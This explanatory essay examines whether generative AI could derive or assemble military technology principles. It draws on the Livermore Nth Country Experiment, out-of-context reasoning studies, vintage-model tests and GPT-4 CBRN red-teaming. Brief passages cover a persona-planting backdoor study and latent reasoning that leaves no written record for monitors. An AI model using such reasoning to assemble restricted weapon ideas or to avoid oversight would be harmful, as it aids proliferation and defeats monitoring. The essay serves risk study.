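# Could generative AI work out military technology on its own? Mechanisms, evidence and consequences for arms proliferation

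## What it would mean for a model to derive a weapon principle

Generative AI models learn patterns from large collections of data and produce new text, images, computer code or molecular designs that follow those patterns. A weapon principle is the physical, chemical, biological or engineering idea that makes a class of weapon or military system work. Governments have long tried to slow the spread of arms partly by keeping such ideas secret. This approach rests on the assumption that anyone who lacks an idea must either get it from someone who has it or be talented enough to rediscover it. A model that could work out the idea on request would weaken that assumption.

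"Work out" can describe several different events. A chatbot might repeat a forgotten paper, combine two papers that nobody had read together, or reason its way to something that no paper contains. A program might also try a million shapes and keep the one that performs best, without anybody understanding why. These cases call for different evidence and probably for different remedies.

### What a model learns, and what developers add

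The models behind chatbots are first trained in a stage called pre-training. A developer feeds enormous amounts of text to a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. At each point in the text, the network predicts the next word or word fragment, and a training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. Nobody enters facts by hand, but the weights come to encode facts, such as the boiling point of water, because this improves the predictions. Predictions about the next line of a worked physics problem also improve if the weights encode something like the method. The facts and methods are mixed together in the weights and hard to inspect.

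The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes how developers refine a model after pre-training. For mathematics and code, they increasingly use a method in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces whatever led to correct ones. Models trained this way write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This matters for any long derivation because the model can set down a partial result, build on it, and sometimes discard it.

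Developers also connect models to tools such as web search, memory and software that runs code. A model that plans, uses tools and acts on the results in a loop is called an agent. If one of its tools is a simulator, a program that calculates how a physical system would behave, the agent can get numerical results for a proposal nobody has made before, which it could not find by reading. According to Bengio and colleagues, general-purpose agents can already operate specialised biological and chemical design software, which lets people use that software who could not have run it themselves.

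### Four routes to one idea

A harmless example shows how the routes differ: why does an aircraft wing produce lift?

In *retrieval*, a model repeats something its training text or search tools already state. It can repeat many explanations of lift, including wrong ones. NASA's teaching page *Equal Transit Theory Interactive* warns that many of the theories of lift in encyclopedias, on websites and in some textbooks are wrong. The most familiar wrong theory is that air passing over the longer upper surface must speed up to rejoin the air passing underneath. A model that only retrieves will give that explanation as fluently as a correct one, so fluency is not evidence of reasoning.

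In *assembly*, a model combines separately published facts into a conclusion that no single source states. Suppose one document gives the Kutta–Joukowski theorem, a standard result of aerodynamics:

L = ρVΓ

Here L is the lift on each metre of wingspan, ρ is the density of the air, V is the speed, and Γ is the circulation, a measure of how strongly the air flows around the wing. Suppose a second document, about thin flat plates, gives the circulation as Γ = πcV sin α, where c is the plate's width from front to back and α its angle to the oncoming air. Neither document states how lift depends on speed alone. Putting the second formula into the first gives

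L = πρcV² sin α

and so doubling the speed quadruples the lift. Every ingredient was in print, and the model supplied only the combination. Correct ingredients are no guarantee, however. Accounts of lift based on Bernoulli's equation (which links a fluid's speed to its pressure) and accounts based on Newton's laws are both right, NASA explains, and the quarrels arise because people misapply the equations or oversimplify the problem.

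*Derivation* is more demanding, because the model must reason from theory or data to a principle that its sources neither state nor spell out in pieces. For example, a model's training text might cover Newton's laws and the general mechanics of fluids but contain nothing about wings, circulation or flight. The model would be deriving a principle if it concluded that a body which turns air downwards must be pushed upwards, and calculated the size of the push. It would also be deriving one if it worked out the formula for lift from a bare table of forces measured on tilted plates.

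The line between assembly and derivation is blurry, because every derivation starts from existing premises, and the sources can already be close to the conclusion or far from it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024), an early set of experiments, includes examples of both. One model, trained on scattered clues about a city that no training document named, could state that the city was Paris, which looks like assembly. Other models were trained only on the outcomes of individual coin flips and could then say whether the coin was biased. This is closer to derivation, because a single flip contains no piece of the answer.

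*Design search* can find a design that works without explaining why. A model proposes many candidates, and a simulator or predictive model scores them. For the wing, a program might generate ten thousand cross-sections, calculate the lift and drag of each, keep the best hundred, vary those and repeat. This could produce an excellent wing, but if asked why it works, the same system might well give the incorrect equal-transit explanation.

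All of this presupposes that models do something besides retrieve, and there is direct evidence on the point. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced answers back to the training documents that had shaped them. The obvious way to do this is to delete a document, train the model again and see what changes, which is hopelessly expensive at this scale. They estimated the effect instead, with a quantity called influence:

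influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

The last term gives the direction in which training on document x pushes the weights θ. H, which describes the curvature of the training loss, converts that push into an estimated shift in the weights. The first term gives the effect of that shift on f, a measure of the probability the model assigns to its own answer.

The team ranked 5 million documents this way for two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, on 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions each. The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. The answer to a reasoning question almost never appeared there, even when it existed elsewhere in the sample. Documents that demonstrated a procedure, such as how to calculate a slope, tended to influence the models' answers to every question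 that needed it.

The result suggests that a model may still be able to reach an answer that was deleted from its training text, provided other documents contain the method. It also suggests that a model's derivations are more like the work of a student who has seen many worked solutions than like invention from nothing. But the reasoning questions were easy (two-step arithmetic, slopes, linear equations), and the documents were only a sample of the training data, so the result doesn't show that a model can derive new physics.

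### From a principle to a fielded weapon

Knowing the principle behind a weapon is only the first of four stages in developing it. The *principle* is the idea that makes the weapon work, as wing lift does for an aircraft. A *design* fixes the dimensions, materials and tolerances in enough detail for a skilled workshop to build from it. A *prototype* is one built example that works under test. A *fielded weapon* is one that an armed force or group can produce, store, maintain and use with trained people.

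A careful reader can often refute a wrong principle on paper, but a flaw in a design may not show until somebody builds it. Bengio and colleagues note that AI-generated protein designs often fail to function as intended, and that researchers need laboratory tests to find the ones that work. They add that the tools can still speed up research, because testing a batch of generated designs takes less time than devising designs by hand.

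A model's contribution on this ladder is called *uplift*, the increase in what a person or group can accomplish with the model compared with what they could accomplish without it. An uplift study estimates this by comparing people who have the model with similar people who do not. Suppose 50 students try to design a working glider with internet access and 20 succeed, while 30 of another 50 succeed with internet access and a model. The uplift is 20 percentage points. If the comparison group had worked from one old textbook instead, the gap would probably have been wider even with the same model, so an uplift figure means little unless the reader knows what the comparison group had.

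Whether a model can derive a weapon principle also doesn't determine how much uplift it provides. Deriving a principle might help nobody if it is already widely published and the real obstacle is machining the parts, while a model that derives nothing might still save a novice weeks of searching.

A builder needs some *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. An experienced glider builder, for example, can feel when resin has begun to set. A model trained on text learns such things only to the extent that someone has described them, although Bengio and colleagues report that current systems can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge, such as when troubleshooting a laboratory procedure.

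### Where the concern was stated

Proliferation is the spread of weapons or weapons capability. *Horizontal* proliferation is their spread to new states or armed groups, and *vertical* proliferation is the growth or improvement of existing arsenals. A model could plausibly contribute to the first by doing the work of specialists that a small group lacks, or to the second by helping a large weapons laboratory work through more designs.

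OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a section on weapons proliferation. It uses NATO's definition, which covers attempts by governments or anyone else to develop, make, acquire, possess, transport or transfer chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, their delivery systems or related materials. Because the definition includes attempts, a group developing such a weapon is already engaged in proliferation before it has a working device. OpenAI focused on CBRN weapons but noted in a footnote that language models could also contribute to the proliferation of conventional arms.

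OpenAI asked red teamers, people who probe a system for dangerous behaviour, to put a set of questions to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. They finished their research sooner with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI thought the main risk was that the model could produce public but hard-to-find information in a form non-experts could follow, and expected people without formal scientific training to benefit most. It said access to GPT-4 was not sufficient by itself, because information is only one "ingredient" of proliferation and a would-be builder also needs controlled materials and laboratory equipment.

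In the terms used above, that is mostly retrieval, with some assembly. In the nearest thing to a test of derivation or design, GPT-4 readily re-engineered some biochemical compounds already described online, but the red teamers could not get it to engineer new ones. Its answers were often too vague to use, longer answers contained more errors, and wrong answers often sounded persuasive. The exercise did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model for such a purpose. These findings are about a 2023 model and are now useful mainly as a starting point. They record what worried a leading developer when its model could find and explain existing information but, as far as its testers could tell, could not come up with anything new.

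In *AI “Born Secret”?*, the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson asked which AI systems the US government should evaluate, given that American law treats certain nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment it exists. They named openly released models that might contain nuclear information in their weights, which is a retrieval problem, and systems capable of autonomous scientific research that "could reconstruct nuclear secrets through tool use". A system of the second kind might contain no secrets when released, and an inspector who searched its training text would find nothing to remove. Zhang and Henderson presented this reconstruction as a possibility that evaluators should examine, and reported no experiment in which a system had done it.

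### Three questions for a claimed case

The answers to three questions determine whether to believe a claim that a model has worked out a piece of military technology on its own.

It is usually hard to rule out that the answer was already in the model's sources. Training sets are too large to search by eye, and test questions often leak into them, a problem known as contamination. Ruis and colleagues cite earlier work showing that even reworded copies of test questions, which the usual filters miss, can affect a model's performance. An agent with web search may also find the answer during the test.

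One way around this is to test on something unpublished. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025) made use of advance knowledge of a report on mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules of ordinary life. Before the report appeared, the study asked biologists with graduate training to predict the consequences of a release. Ten had the help of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two had only web search. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but with two people in one of them, the study could have detected only an enormous effect. The design is more valuable than the result, though it excludes only retrieval of the finished report. Much of the underlying biology was public, so a correct answer could still have been pieced together from existing work.

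People can supply much of a principle that a model appears to derive. An aerodynamicist who asks a model whether circulation might explain lift has already given it most of the principle. Selecting among the answers afterwards can contribute as much. If a model gives the right explanation once in a hundred attempts, an expert who collects two hundred attempts has about an 87% chance of seeing it at least once, and will recognise it. A novice given the same answers could not pick it out. Published examples can hide this selection. OpenAI acknowledged that the sample outputs in its safety documentation were "cherry picked" to illustrate particular risks, which is reasonable for a warning but not for a measurement. A claim of independent derivation needs a full record of who chose the problem, what hints the model was given, how many runs failed, and who decided which answer was right.

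*Did anyone check the result physically?* The lift formula above shows why this matters. It predicts that lift keeps rising as the plate tilts and is greatest when the plate stands upright against the wind. Real wings stall past a certain angle, when the air stops following the upper surface and lift drops. The formula misses this because the theorem holds only for flow that stays attached. A design search that used the formula as its simulator would give the upright plate the top score.

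For weapons, a physical check is often illegal, secret or too dangerous to attempt. Bengio and colleagues describe how national security law and the treaties on biological and chemical weapons constrain even studies of AI assistance, so researchers often measure performance on harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Much of the public evidence therefore comes from tasks that only resemble the dangerous ones, and researchers have to argue case by case how close the resemblance is.

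## Assembling a restricted idea from public facts

Deriving the formula for lift took two documents and one substitution. A government that wants to keep a weapon principle secret faces the same problem on a larger scale, because someone may be able to deduce the secret from twenty public documents even if each is harmless on its own. Physicists at an American weapons laboratory tested whether this could be done for nuclear weapons in the 1960s, and a student tried to do it on his own a decade later. Since 2024, researchers have been testing whether language models can make similar deductions, using harmless facts.

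### From scattered facts to a conclusion

Suppose a bakery keeps a biscuit recipe secret. A model with web search starts by collecting public information related to the recipe. The label lists the ingredients in order of weight, and the nutrition table lists 20 grams of fat per 100 grams of biscuit. A cookery reference lists butter as about 80% fat. In an old interview, a baker mentions a slow oven.

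The model then links these facts. If butter is the only fatty ingredient, the weight b of butter in 100 grams of biscuit must satisfy

0.8b = 20

so b is 25 grams, a number that appears in none of the sources. The sugar follows in much the same way, and the order of the label puts limits on the flour. But nobody ever published the oven temperature, so the model fills the gap with 150 °C, because other recipes use "slow oven" to mean something like that. Then it writes out the recipe, in which the calculated 25 grams and the guessed 150 °C look equally solid.

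This can go wrong at several points. If the biscuit also contains ground almonds, some of the fat comes from them and the butter estimate is too high. If the dough has to rest overnight but no one wrote that down, nothing in the public record shows that a step is missing. Baking the biscuit is the only sure way to find either mistake.

Errors also build up along a chain. If each link is right 95% of the time and the links fail independently, a chain of ten is right about 60% of the time and a chain of twenty about 36%. Someone who can check each link before adding the next avoids most of this buildup, so success depends heavily on the feedback that the person or model assembling the idea receives.

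Models have some protection against bad sources. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which models absorbed more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones, but only when the training data contained outcomes that agreed with the reliable sources and contradicted the others. The public record of a secret technology often lacks such outcomes.

### The Nth Country Experiment

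The best-documented human attempt took place at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, where the United States designed nuclear weapons. American intelligence analysts spent the 1950s asking which country would be the fourth to get the bomb. After France tested one in 1960, they began to speak of an unspecified "Nth country" (National Security Archive, 2025). Livermore wanted to know how hard the design work would be for such a country, so it tested whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified material alone (Frank, 1967, *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*).

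David Dobson and David Pipkorn started in the spring of 1964, and Robert Selden joined them a year later. All three had received their doctorates in 1964, on subjects such as liquid helium and the magnetic properties of nuclei, and none had trained in the specialised physics of weapons design. Their task was to design a weapon with a "militarily significant yield". The laboratory excluded the production of nuclear material, engineering and fabrication, so the experiment tested only whether they could produce a design on paper.

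*Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) describes the experiment's rules. The physicists could read anything unclassified. They worked inside the laboratory's secured site and held security clearances, because American law would immediately classify whatever they designed as Restricted Data. To avoid giving them hints, even unintentionally, the laboratory isolated them from its other staff and required them to submit every technical question in writing to an overseeing committee.

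The answers to those questions are the main reason to be cautious about comparing the three with a model. Laboratory staff ran calculations and experiments for them on request, including a few controlled explosions. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) reports that the physicists wrote down a test they wanted and an intermediary passed it to bomb designers whose names they did not know. The designers worked out the result and sent it back. The staff had orders never to volunteer anything. Dobson and colleagues compare them to a New Englander who is asked by a tourist whether a road goes to Boston and says yes, without mentioning that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

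That is a strict rule, and the written exchanges had drawbacks. The physicists put off some requests because they didn't want to look foolish, and they spent a lot of time on wording. They also had no colleagues to argue with, which Frank thought deprived them of something vital. Still, each literal answer from a weapons laboratory gave them a trustworthy result for a case they had chosen themselves, which they couldn't have got from a library. They could then drop an idea that failed.

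Livermore expected the experiment to last a year. The physicists submitted their final design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, much of it half-time. Dobson and colleagues attributed almost half of that effort to the final report and other documentation. The physicists kept underestimating the remaining work. In the autumn of 1965 they thought some further calculations would take "a month or two", but the calculations led them, as they later wrote, to a completely new level of understanding, and finishing the design took most of another year.

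So the experiment was only partly assembly. The physicists took the basic ideas from the public literature and then calculated things they had not read, which is at least partly derivation. The case is better evidence that good physicists could get from the public literature to a design, if they also had computing, experiments and time, than that libraries already contained the design, as people sometimes claim.

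The laboratory evaluated the design on paper in April 1967, but nobody built the device. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the summary report, told the physicists that it "would have made a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Dobson recalled hearing this only after their last briefing at Livermore, although the 1969 report refers to test results that the laboratory gave them in April 1967. Most of the detailed evaluation remains secret, so outsiders have to rely on the laboratory's experts for the judgment that the design was good.

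It also involved only one team, so it can't establish a success rate. When asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested they could not and placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

Livermore could say publicly that the experiment had used only unclassified sources and had succeeded. The odd legal result, which matters for the question of assembly, was that almost any further detail was secret. Someone who heard the briefing joked that it should be classified as "Unclassified-Restricted Data", since the secret details all came from unclassified material.

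### A term paper at Princeton

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, tried something similar with far less help. According to Lange's *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a column in the university's alumni magazine, Phillips needed a good mark in a seminar on disarmament and arms control taught by Harold Feiveson and the physicist Freeman Dyson, so he looked for public information about building an atomic bomb. He found most of what he needed, guessed at one component, and got an A.

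Briefly's *How large language models can reconstruct forbidden knowledge*, a summary of a Fast Company article, lists Phillips's sources as textbooks, declassified reports and enquiries to companies. Dyson had agreed to advise Phillips on the condition that he would not give him any classified information. Dyson was later alarmed by the part of the paper in which Phillips described how he had got the information. Dyson said it "gave me the shivers" that a twenty-year-old could collect it so quickly. Time described the legal position much as Livermore had, saying that the source material was all public but became a top-secret document once it was put together.

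Phillips's paper resembles the biscuit recipe because he filled a gap with a plausible guess. No laboratory ran a calculation for him, and nobody tested the result. According to Lange, people at Princeton argued for months about whether the design would work. The A that Dyson gave the paper is some evidence that Phillips put the information together correctly, but the paper is much stronger evidence that the information was easy to collect.

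In this respect, Phillips resembles a model working alone more than the Livermore physicists do. According to the article that Briefly summarises, language models can already do what he did, "only faster, broader, at scale", because they can read and consolidate thousands of documents in seconds. That seems right for collecting the information. Whether a model can also link the pieces correctly has to be tested, and the experiments on this mostly use cities, coins and arithmetic.

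### The unnamed city

A model that has the documents in its context window, the text it is currently working with, can write out the links between them one at a time, and a reader can follow them. A model can also link facts without writing out the steps. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses the term *out-of-context reasoning* for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that takes nontrivial reasoning, but the reasoning does not appear in its context window. The reasoning may take place inside the network as it answers, or partly during training. So a developer who deletes a dangerous fact from the training text might still leave enough hints for the model to recover it.

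The Paris experiment in *Connecting the Dots*, by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, tested this. The researchers gave five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) code names, such as City 50337 for Paris. They then trained GPT-3.5 further on thousands of short statements about the distance or direction between a coded city and a known one. One statement put City 50337 at 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model couldn't identify a coded city from a near neighbour, and added noise to the distances so that it couldn't match them to memorised figures.

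A single distance says little. If the known city has latitude φ₁ and longitude λ₁, the Earth has radius R, and the distance is d, then the unknown latitude φ and longitude λ must satisfy

cos(d/R) = sin φ₁ sin φ + cos φ₁ cos φ cos(λ − λ₁)

This equation describes a circle on the globe. The circle around Sydney passes through Paris and many other places. A second circle usually narrows the location to two points and a third usually leaves one, though averaging out the noise takes more clues. To name that point, the model also needed to know from its earlier training that Paris is there.

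The researchers trained ten models this way, with 5,045 statements per city, and then asked what each code name stood for. The models had seen no such questions in the extra training and had to answer without writing out their reasoning. On average they gave the right city 56% of the time. Questions about local food required a further step beyond identifying the location, and the models gave the right food 57% probability when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

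Results on the other four tasks were mixed:

- In the coin-flip task, the models' answers let the researchers tell a coin with a 70% chance of heads from one with an 80% chance in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5, and in all 8 for GPT-4. A statistician would need at least 122 flips to make that distinction with 90% confidence.
- Given only inputs and outputs of 19 simple arithmetic functions, GPT-3.5 could write down the definitions of most of the simple ones but struggled with more complex ones. It was weak at combining two hidden functions.
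- In a logic puzzle with hidden true-or-false values, GPT-3.5 gave the correct values 80% probability on average.
- When the data came from a mixture of two functions and no code name hinted that there was anything to identify, GPT-3.5 beat the baseline but did poorly in absolute terms.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. But they thought models of that time were unlikely to make such inferences in cases that matter for safety, because a real case would need much more complex reasoning. The study's training sets were also unusually convenient, because every statement was a clue, whereas most documents in ordinary training text have nothing to do with any particular secret.

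### What happened when others tried it

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, a newer model whose parameters anyone can download. They trained small add-on matrices and left the original weights unchanged. With add-ons in every layer, the model learned almost nothing it could use on the test questions. With an add-on in a single layer, it did well on a simple function and had some success with the cities. The effect therefore also appears in a second family of models, but it depends heavily on the training method and was weaker with more trainable parameters.

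They also offered an explanation. If h is the pattern of activity inside the network at some point, the extra training amounted roughly to replacing it with

h + v

where v is a nearly constant "steering vector" that pushes the network towards a concept. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already has an internal representation of Paris, connected to everything else it has learned about the city, and that training on the distances finds a way to switch it on. They call this a fuzzy hypothesis. In its favour, training the vector alone produced the same kind of generalisation. But separate training runs produced rather different vectors for the same function, and these did not much resemble the one that a direct comparison of the code name with the real concept would predict.

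If the hypothesis is right, it narrows what hidden assembly can do. Scattered clues could lead a model to a concept it already has under another name, but it's much less clear that they could lead it to one it never acquired. A widely described weapon principle with a few passages deleted would be closer to the Paris case than an unpublished principle would.

A result from Jan Betley and colleagues fits the same pattern. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, they trained a model on 90 details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, each harmless and not enough on its own to identify anyone, and the model adopted his persona. The assembly is impressive, but the model had certainly learned about Hitler in earlier training.

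*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), by Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans, provides more direct evidence. The researchers taught invented facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, then asked questions that required combining two facts. The models did well when they wrote out the steps. When they didn't, they failed if both facts were invented, but could succeed if they already knew one of them. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues studied simpler chains of inference. For example, they trained a model on a < b and b < c, then tested it on a < c. They found that performance changed with the complexity of the task.

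Newer models are better at combining facts they already know. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked models to answer immediately questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions right and 34% of the three-step ones. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, though it did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. If every step had the same independent chance of success, a model that got 60% on two steps would get about 46% on three. Gemini's accuracy fell further than that, though the questions also differed. As Evans points out, researchers often can't rule out that a model remembered such an answer.

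In these tests, the model cannot write out its reasoning, a serious handicap that an ordinary user has no reason to impose. In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 essentially failed the city task when the researchers put up to 200 clues in its prompt and did not let it reason in writing. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) similarly found that ordinary language models had trouble applying a structure they had picked up from the prompt to a new task. But most of the tested models that write out a chain of thought before answering did reasonably well. The hidden-assembly scores are therefore probably far too low as estimates of what a current model can put together when it has search tools and can reason in writing.

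A separate worry is whether someone monitoring a model would notice it assembling a restricted idea from public facts. If the model writes down its steps, the monitor can inspect them. Assembly without written steps leaves no such record, but so far it looks shallow and unreliable.

### What the physicists had that a model may lack

Dobson said years later, in an interview that Nautilus quotes, that his team's big advantage over the inventors of the atomic bomb was that "we knew it could work". A current model has this advantage for any weapon that already exists, because its training text describes the weapon and roughly what it does. This removes a large part of the search, since a failed attempt means the attempt was wrong, not that the goal is impossible. The model loses this advantage for a weapon nobody has built. GPT-3.5 did poorly on the mixture of functions in *Connecting the Dots*,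 a very small version of that situation in which nothing indicated that there was a hidden pattern to name.

The physicists could also judge much of their own work. In 1965 they had a complete early design, but none of them proposed submitting it because they felt that whatever they submitted had to work. They spent much of the following year satisfying themselves that their estimates were adequate. A current model has part of this ability. It can redo a calculation, run code and detect disagreements between sources. But it can't establish from public text alone that the text omits something essential, and those checks won't catch a wrong number that every public source repeats. The Livermore physicists could consult a laboratory. A model has an equivalent only if somebody connects it to a reliable simulator or an experiment, or if an expert corrects it along the way.

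Dobson and colleagues thought that coming up with the right questions had been a major part of the problem, even with a laboratory available. A model working for a novice would have to find those questions itself.

The three person-years are harder to compare with the time a model would need. Much of that time went on writing the report, wording requests and working half-time, and a model would need very little of it. A model can also read far faster than three people, and several copies can run at once. It is not clear that a model could learn from a long project as the physicists did when they found, after eighteen months, that they had misjudged the problem and changed their understanding of it. The experiments on cities and coins used short puzzles, which don't test this ability.

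## Deriving principles absent from the training text

In the city and coin puzzles, the answer was a short inference from the clues. Deriving a principle that no source states, even in pieces, is harder for a model and harder for researchers to test. Researchers can grade a test only if they know the right answer, and a known answer has usually been published, so a modern model has probably been trained on it.

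If a user asks a current chatbot to derive Max Planck's 1900 law for the light that a hot object gives off, the chatbot will probably produce a convincing derivation, with a few false starts if the user asks for them. But many textbooks contain that derivation, so nobody can tell from the output whether the model reasoned its way to the law or repeated it from its training text.

Researchers also can't assume that their test questions were absent from a model's training text. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) covered 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, which have only been pre-trained, could reproduce entire test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Scoring those examples as zero substantially lowered some models' scores and changed the ranking.

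A less direct check found no such problem. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks AI agents to rediscover published research findings, compared their performance on tasks from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. If the agents had been remembering papers, they should have done better on the older ones, but they showed no consistent advantage on tasks of the same difficulty. *FIRE-Bench* calls this analysis coarse because cutoff dates are approximate and each category had few tasks. The result is weaker evidence than a model reproducing a test question it was not given.

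Even a model that had never read the answer might infer from the test question that one exists, and the Livermore physicists also had the advantage of knowing this. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues try to reduce such cues by recasting landmark discoveries as conceptual puzzles without the vocabulary of their field, then asking a model to reconstruct the solution. This removes the easiest cue, the discovery's name. But the puzzle's author knows the solution and chooses which facts to include, whereas the original discoverer had to pick them out from many irrelevant ones.

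Researchers can test this more cleanly by training a model only on text from before a discovery, or by inventing a world whose laws nobody has published.

### Models whose reading stops in 1930

A vintage model is a language model trained only on text published before a chosen historical date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released one called Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Chester Carlson invented xerography, a way to copy a page without wet ink, in 1938. If Talkie described xerography when asked how to copy a page without wet ink, it could not be repeating an account of Carlson's invention, provided no later text had slipped into its training data.

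One way to check the cutoff is to measure how much later events surprise the model. Levine and colleagues did this with the New York Times's "On This Day" events. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, used a similar measure on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025:

surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length of the description in bytes

P is the probability the model assigns to the whole description. If a description is 100 bytes long (roughly 100 letters) and the model gives it a probability of 2⁻⁹⁰, the surprise is 0.9 bits per byte. A description that the model predicts less well might get 2⁻¹³⁰, or 1.3 bits per byte. For the vintage models, surprise began to rise around the cutoff and was higher after it. For Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, it stayed roughly flat. This difference is expected if the cutoffs mostly work.

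The same measure is an unreliable way to find foreseeable discoveries, because a later invention can score low on surprise for other reasons. The description may be generic ("a treaty was signed in Geneva" is easy to predict in any decade), or the training text may have covered the event after all.

Talkie's training data certainly includes some text from after its cutoff date. Luo and colleagues count the model's ability to name the American president in 1936 as a leak. Franklin Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, so a lucky guess is possible, but leaks of this kind are common and have mundane causes. For example, scanned old books carry modern library stamps and catalogue entries, and an earlier model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 would write "Digitized by Google".

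Luo and colleagues filtered out such traces when they built their own model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. The model still contained information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to long-running publications. The library catalogue had dated these by their first volume, so later volumes passed the filter.

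Turning a vintage model into a chatbot can also expose it to modern knowledge, because developers usually use modern models to write example answers or grade the vintage model's answers. GPT-1900, a smaller model trained on text from before 1900, learned to converse from answers that modern models had written freely. For TypewriterLM, the researchers accepted an example answer only if its words came from a passage published before 1913, apart from a short list of grammatical words.

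To measure leakage, they asked each model about events on both sides of its cutoff. They also gave the base versions a set of easy school science questions:

| Model | Parameters | Text ends | Earlier events recalled, strict marking | Later events leaked, lenient marking | Easy school science (base version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.9% | 55.8% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.6% | 43.3% |
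| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 5.6% | 0.2% | 36.7% |

The leakage rates are low partly because the models are weak. A model that can't reproduce most of the pre-cutoff information in its training data won't reproduce much of the later information that leaked in, either. A low average rate also doesn't make a test of derivation reliable, because one leaked passage about the discovery in question is enough to spoil the result.

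The scores in the last column are the more serious problem. Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of Talkie's size, scored 77.4% on the same science questions. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, found that Talkie's base version was the best of the models it tested at judging which passages were probable for their period. But on knowledge questions that required written answers, Talkie's chat version scored 22.6, against 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. If Talkie fails to derive the physics of the 1930s, that would be almost no evidence of what a capable model could do with the same training text.

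A bigger vintage model would help. According to The Decoder's *here is what an llm that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, Talkie's developers were aiming for a model at the level of GPT-3 by summer 2026, and estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens (word fragments) of historical text, enough to match GPT-3.5. *Chronologic*, which came out in September, still used the 13-billion-parameter version. Even GPT-3.5 is a modest reasoner by current standards, and it struggled with the more complex arithmetic functions in *Connecting the Dots*. The supply of old text is also finite. Researchers therefore don't yet have a model that might be good enough to derive the answer and hasn't already read it.

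### Inventing the physics

The alternative is to test a current model on invented laws of nature. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) described what an observer would see in three worlds with unfamiliar physics and gave the descriptions to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model had to propose rules that explained the observations, restate them precisely, use them to predict new situations, and then review its own work. Each step took place in a fresh session, with only the model's own earlier written answers carried over. Two language models marked the results, with a human audit if they disagreed too often.

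In the simplest world, force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration:

F = mv

The prompt described in plain language a block that moves at full speed the moment someone pulls it and stops the moment they let go, but it never stated the rule. Six of the 15 trials passed. This somewhat understates the models' performance, because three of the failures were GPT-5.5 runs that got all the rules and predictions right but listed the rules in a redundant or disorganised way. Nine trials passed on the physics alone, including all five from GPT-5.5. Gemini passed one and reverted to Newtonian physics in its other four, although this contradicted the observations.

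Six of 15 trials also passed in a world that followed Aristotle's mechanics, but that test is less informative about derivation. Aristotle's mechanics appeared many times in the models' training text, nearly always with the comment that he was wrong, and part of the task was to avoid modern concepts. Zhang marked Claude down for mentioning the modern result about a feather and an iron ball, even though the answer ruled out using it. This part of the task measures how well a model can set aside modern knowledge, and someone looking for a weapon principle would have no reason to require that.

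No trial passed in the third world, where every directly measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second. A weight on a spring that starts with a swing of 10 centimetres should, after 100 seconds, have a swing of

10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 centimetres

The models had to notice that the same rate governed springs, cooling cups, spinning tops and orbits, and then calculate with it. They got the direction of change right in all 60 numerical predictions, but got the size wrong in 23 by reverting to standard physics. A typical error was to assume that the 1% loss applied to energy. Since a spring's energy depends on the square of its swing, this would leave a swing of about 6.1 centimetres.

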